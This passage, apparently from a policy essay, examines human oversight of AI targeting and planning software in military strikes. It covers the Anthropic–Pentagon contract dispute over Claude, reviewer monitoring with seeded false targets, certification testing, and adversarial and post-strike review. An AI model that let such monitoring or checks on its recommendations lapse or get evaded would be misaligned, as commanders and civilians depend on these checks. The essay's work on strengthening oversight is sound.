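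The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, despite the California ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

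The June memorandum also addresses this kind of dispute by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though this requirement can be waived for up to a year.

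Armed forces have good reason not to want a supplier to switch off their software during a battle, and elected governments usually decide which lawful operations to carry out. A supplier may know better than its customer what a model can't do reliably. But neither position would have done much to improve oversight of recommended strikes. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's two bans apparently left the Pentagon free to use Claude for planning, so a person could approve a bad plan that Claude had helped write without breaching either ban.

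### Procedures for checking a recommendation

An armed force can do more by changing how its staff work. Nobody appears to have tested the following procedures on real strike decisions, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning about how they would operate.

One procedure would have the officer record a judgment before seeing the software's score. The officer would review the photographs, the other evidence and the commander's aim, then write down what the target is, how sure they are and who else might depend on the target. If the score then conflicted with the officer's judgment, a second officer would review the case, and anyone who changed their answer would have to name the evidence that persuaded them.

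This is stricter than the experiments in which people wrote down an answer and often abandoned it, because changing an answer here has consequences. At five minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, roughly a third of the 240 hours available each day with ten reviewers always on duty. However, officers can tell from a target's presence in the queue that the software recommended it. The staff could mix in sites that the software had rejected, so that officers could not assume every case was a recommendation.

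One safeguard is to have different people find targets and approve them. People who find targets usually have a reason to want them approved, especially if their superiors count targets. Companies handle a similar conflict by barring employees from approving payments they requested. For strikes, the approving officers would need a different superior from the finders, no quota, and access to the original evidence. If they only reread the finders' database, they would prevent some wishful thinking but would not catch a wrong entry.

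Independent testers could certify planning software before an armed force buys it by running it on simulated towns. They would include some towns where wells or hospitals depend on a military target, and would deliberately leave some databases out of date. They would record how often the software proposed a harmful plan or failed to warn about old data. If it made no such mistake in 300 varied tests, they could be about 95% confident that its error rate on similar cases was below 1%. The tests would provide little evidence about how it would perform on different kinds of towns.

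Certificates also go out of date. The directive requires a new senior review when changes to an autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets take it outside what officials approved. The same rule would make sense for planning software, but it would conflict with the June memorandum, which calls for giving national security staff the newest commercial models quickly. Unless testers automated much of their work, certificates would describe models that officers no longer used.

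For each strike it proposes, targeting software could log the model version, the age of the data, the time each reviewer spent, the decision and the reason for it. The log would show how often reviewers rejected proposals, and whether the software kept proposing a kind of target that they kept rejecting.

A high approval rate could mean either careless review or good proposals, so commanders need another way to test reviewers. Airports check their baggage screeners by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. A headquarters could similarly add false targets to the queue, provided the software made it impossible to send them to a weapon. If a team caught 10 of 20 false targets in a day, its estimated detection rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. A few weeks of such tests would give a much better estimate.

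In an adversarial review, a separate team would try to show that a highly ranked plan was harmful. For each target, the team would ask what would stop working after the strike, who relies on it, how long repairs would take and what else has been hit nearby. It would call local engineers or aid workers when it could do so without revealing the plan. Team members should get credit for finding problems, because otherwise the easiest way to please headquarters is to find none.

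A team that worked in shifts and spent two hours on each plan could examine only 36 plans in a 72-hour planning cycle, so it would have to choose them carefully. Good candidates include plans that attack power, water or transport, and plans that experienced officers would be unlikely to propose. A casualty estimate of zero should not exempt a plan from review, and the team should review related strikes together, such as those on the island's four bridges.

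**Review after strikes.** Investigators would examine a random sample of strikes, including those that seemed to go well, and return to the area's hospitals and waterworks one month and three months after each strike. They would compare actual deaths with the estimate made beforehand, correct the database and the no-strike list, and report errors to the software's developers. A review comes too late for the first victims, and investigators often can't reach enemy territory, but it could stop a planning system from proposing the same kind of harmful strike again.

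### Three ways a strike can go wrong

The table shows how well the rules and procedures address three failures. In the first, a database still lists a school as part of a naval base, as happened at Minab. In the second, an officer approves a target without properly reading the evidence. In the third, the data is correct and the plan meets every written limit, but it cuts off a town or poisons a village's wells.

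| Rule or procedure | Stale data | Hurried approval | Lawful plan that does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Requires auditable data, but only for weapons | Requires clear controls on weapons, but not a minimum review time | Does not cover planning software |
| US, UK and NATO AI principles | Little help without a specific check on the data | Make someone responsible, but set no minimum check | Little help until someone turns them into a test |
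| NATO targeting doctrine | Requires staff to test the intelligence | Adds stages, though staff can rush each one | Checks mainly that the target is lawful |
| UN draft | Does not cover headquarters databases | Does not cover targets that people approve | Does not cover planning software |
| Duty to verify | Includes the reliability of information | Weaker when officers can say more checking was not feasible | Satisfied if the target is military |
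| Anthropic's contract limits | No help | Would keep a person involved, however briefly | No help if a person approves |
| Judgment recorded first | Helps if the officer has recent evidence | Helps, because the officer must look before seeing the score | Helps only if the form asks who depends on the target |
| Separate finders and approvers | Helps if approvers use other data | Helps if approvers have no quota | Little help by itself |
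| Certification before purchase | Can test for missing warnings | Can test the screen with busy officers | Can find harms like those in the tests |
| Logs and false targets | Show whether reviewers catch old entries | Show approvals that take seconds | Little help until someone discovers a harm |
| Adversarial review | Good for the few plans examined | Good for the few plans examined | Probably the best chance before a strike |
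| Review after strikes | Corrects the entry for next time | Can reveal a skipped check | Can find delayed deaths, but only afterwards |

The official standards are weakest against the third failure, partly because they concentrate on who decides, and a human commander did decide to bomb the pump. The procedures work better when they require someone to ask what the target does for civilians, but the answer depends on information that targeting databases may not hold. Armed forces could collect it in peacetime by mapping which hospitals, wells and waterworks depend on which pumps, substations and bridges. Such a map would go out of date too, and an enemy could exploit it by moving military equipment onto the protected sites.

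### The objection about speed

All these procedures take time, and an enemy may not use them. The June memorandum warns that America's competitors are deploying military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If one side takes ten minutes to approve a strike and the other takes ten seconds, the slower side may lose soldiers, and perhaps the war. A long war can also kill more civilians than a few mistaken strikes would, so commanders can make this objection and still care about civilians.

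Much of the speed advantage would remain after a human review, however. In the Air Force trial, a machine took 10 seconds to produce a plan and a person took 16 minutes. Adding a five-minute check to each would bring the totals to about 5 and 21 minutes, so the machine would still be about four times as fast. The review would remove most of the hundredfold advantage in drafting, but that advantage matters only if aircraft, crews and weapons are ready to act on a plan within seconds. Often they are not, and staff can review one plan while an aircraft is flying towards the target of another.

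Staff can also do the slowest checks early. A bridge, a pump or a naval base does not move, so officers can study it weeks before a war and confirm shortly before the strike that nothing has changed. If they have more fixed targets than they can check, they can attack the checked ones first. This may give the enemy time to move equipment out of the others, but that is a much smaller disadvantage than losing a race to fire first.

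Human review can also help the side that conducts it. An enemy who knows that software selects targets can plant false signals and decoys to make that side waste missiles or attack civilians. A fast system without review would be easier to fool and could also hit friendly troops, one of Gallego's concerns.

The reply fails when a few minutes decide the result. A ship's crew has no time to deliberate over an incoming missile, and the directive already exempts some defensive weapons from senior review for this reason. A mobile launcher preparing to fire on a city is a harder case, because it may be parked beside a block of flats. Staff can agree in advance on the weapons, areas and civilian risks they would accept, and practise the decision. But when the launcher appears, the officer may have two minutes, and these procedures can't supply facts about the building that nobody has collected.
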